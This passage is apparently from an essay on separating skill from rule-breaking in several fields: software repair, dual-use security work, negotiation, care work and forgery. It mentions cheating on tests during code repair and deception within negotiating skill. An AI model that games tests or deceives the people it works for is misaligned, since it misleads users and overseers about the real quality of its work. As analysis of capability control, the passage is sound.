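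3. Software repair. The firm can lock the tests and measure the honest lead. But cheating draws on the same knowledge as repairing, and whether an edit counts as cheating depends on the project.
4. Security research and other work whose results can help or harm. The skill serves either end almost perfectly, which is why nobody can remove the harmful half of it. Siddiqui and colleagues list this kind of knowledge among the main obstacles to capability control. A developer has to rely on the model's values, or on outside safeguards, to govern when it uses the skill.
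5. Negotiation, selling and persuasion. Part of a successful negotiator's lead may come from deception, and good deception leaves few signs in the record, so the split is hard to measure. People also disagree about where bluffing ends and lying begins.
6. Nursing, teaching and other care. Norms help define what it is to do these well, so a score that ignores them measures something else, such as a quiet ward. A learner can take particular techniques from anyone, but it needs trusted people who are themselves skilled to show how to combine them.
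7. Tasks that consist of the violation, such as forging a signature. There is no compliant version, so none of the lead survives, although the steady hand might be useful for something else.
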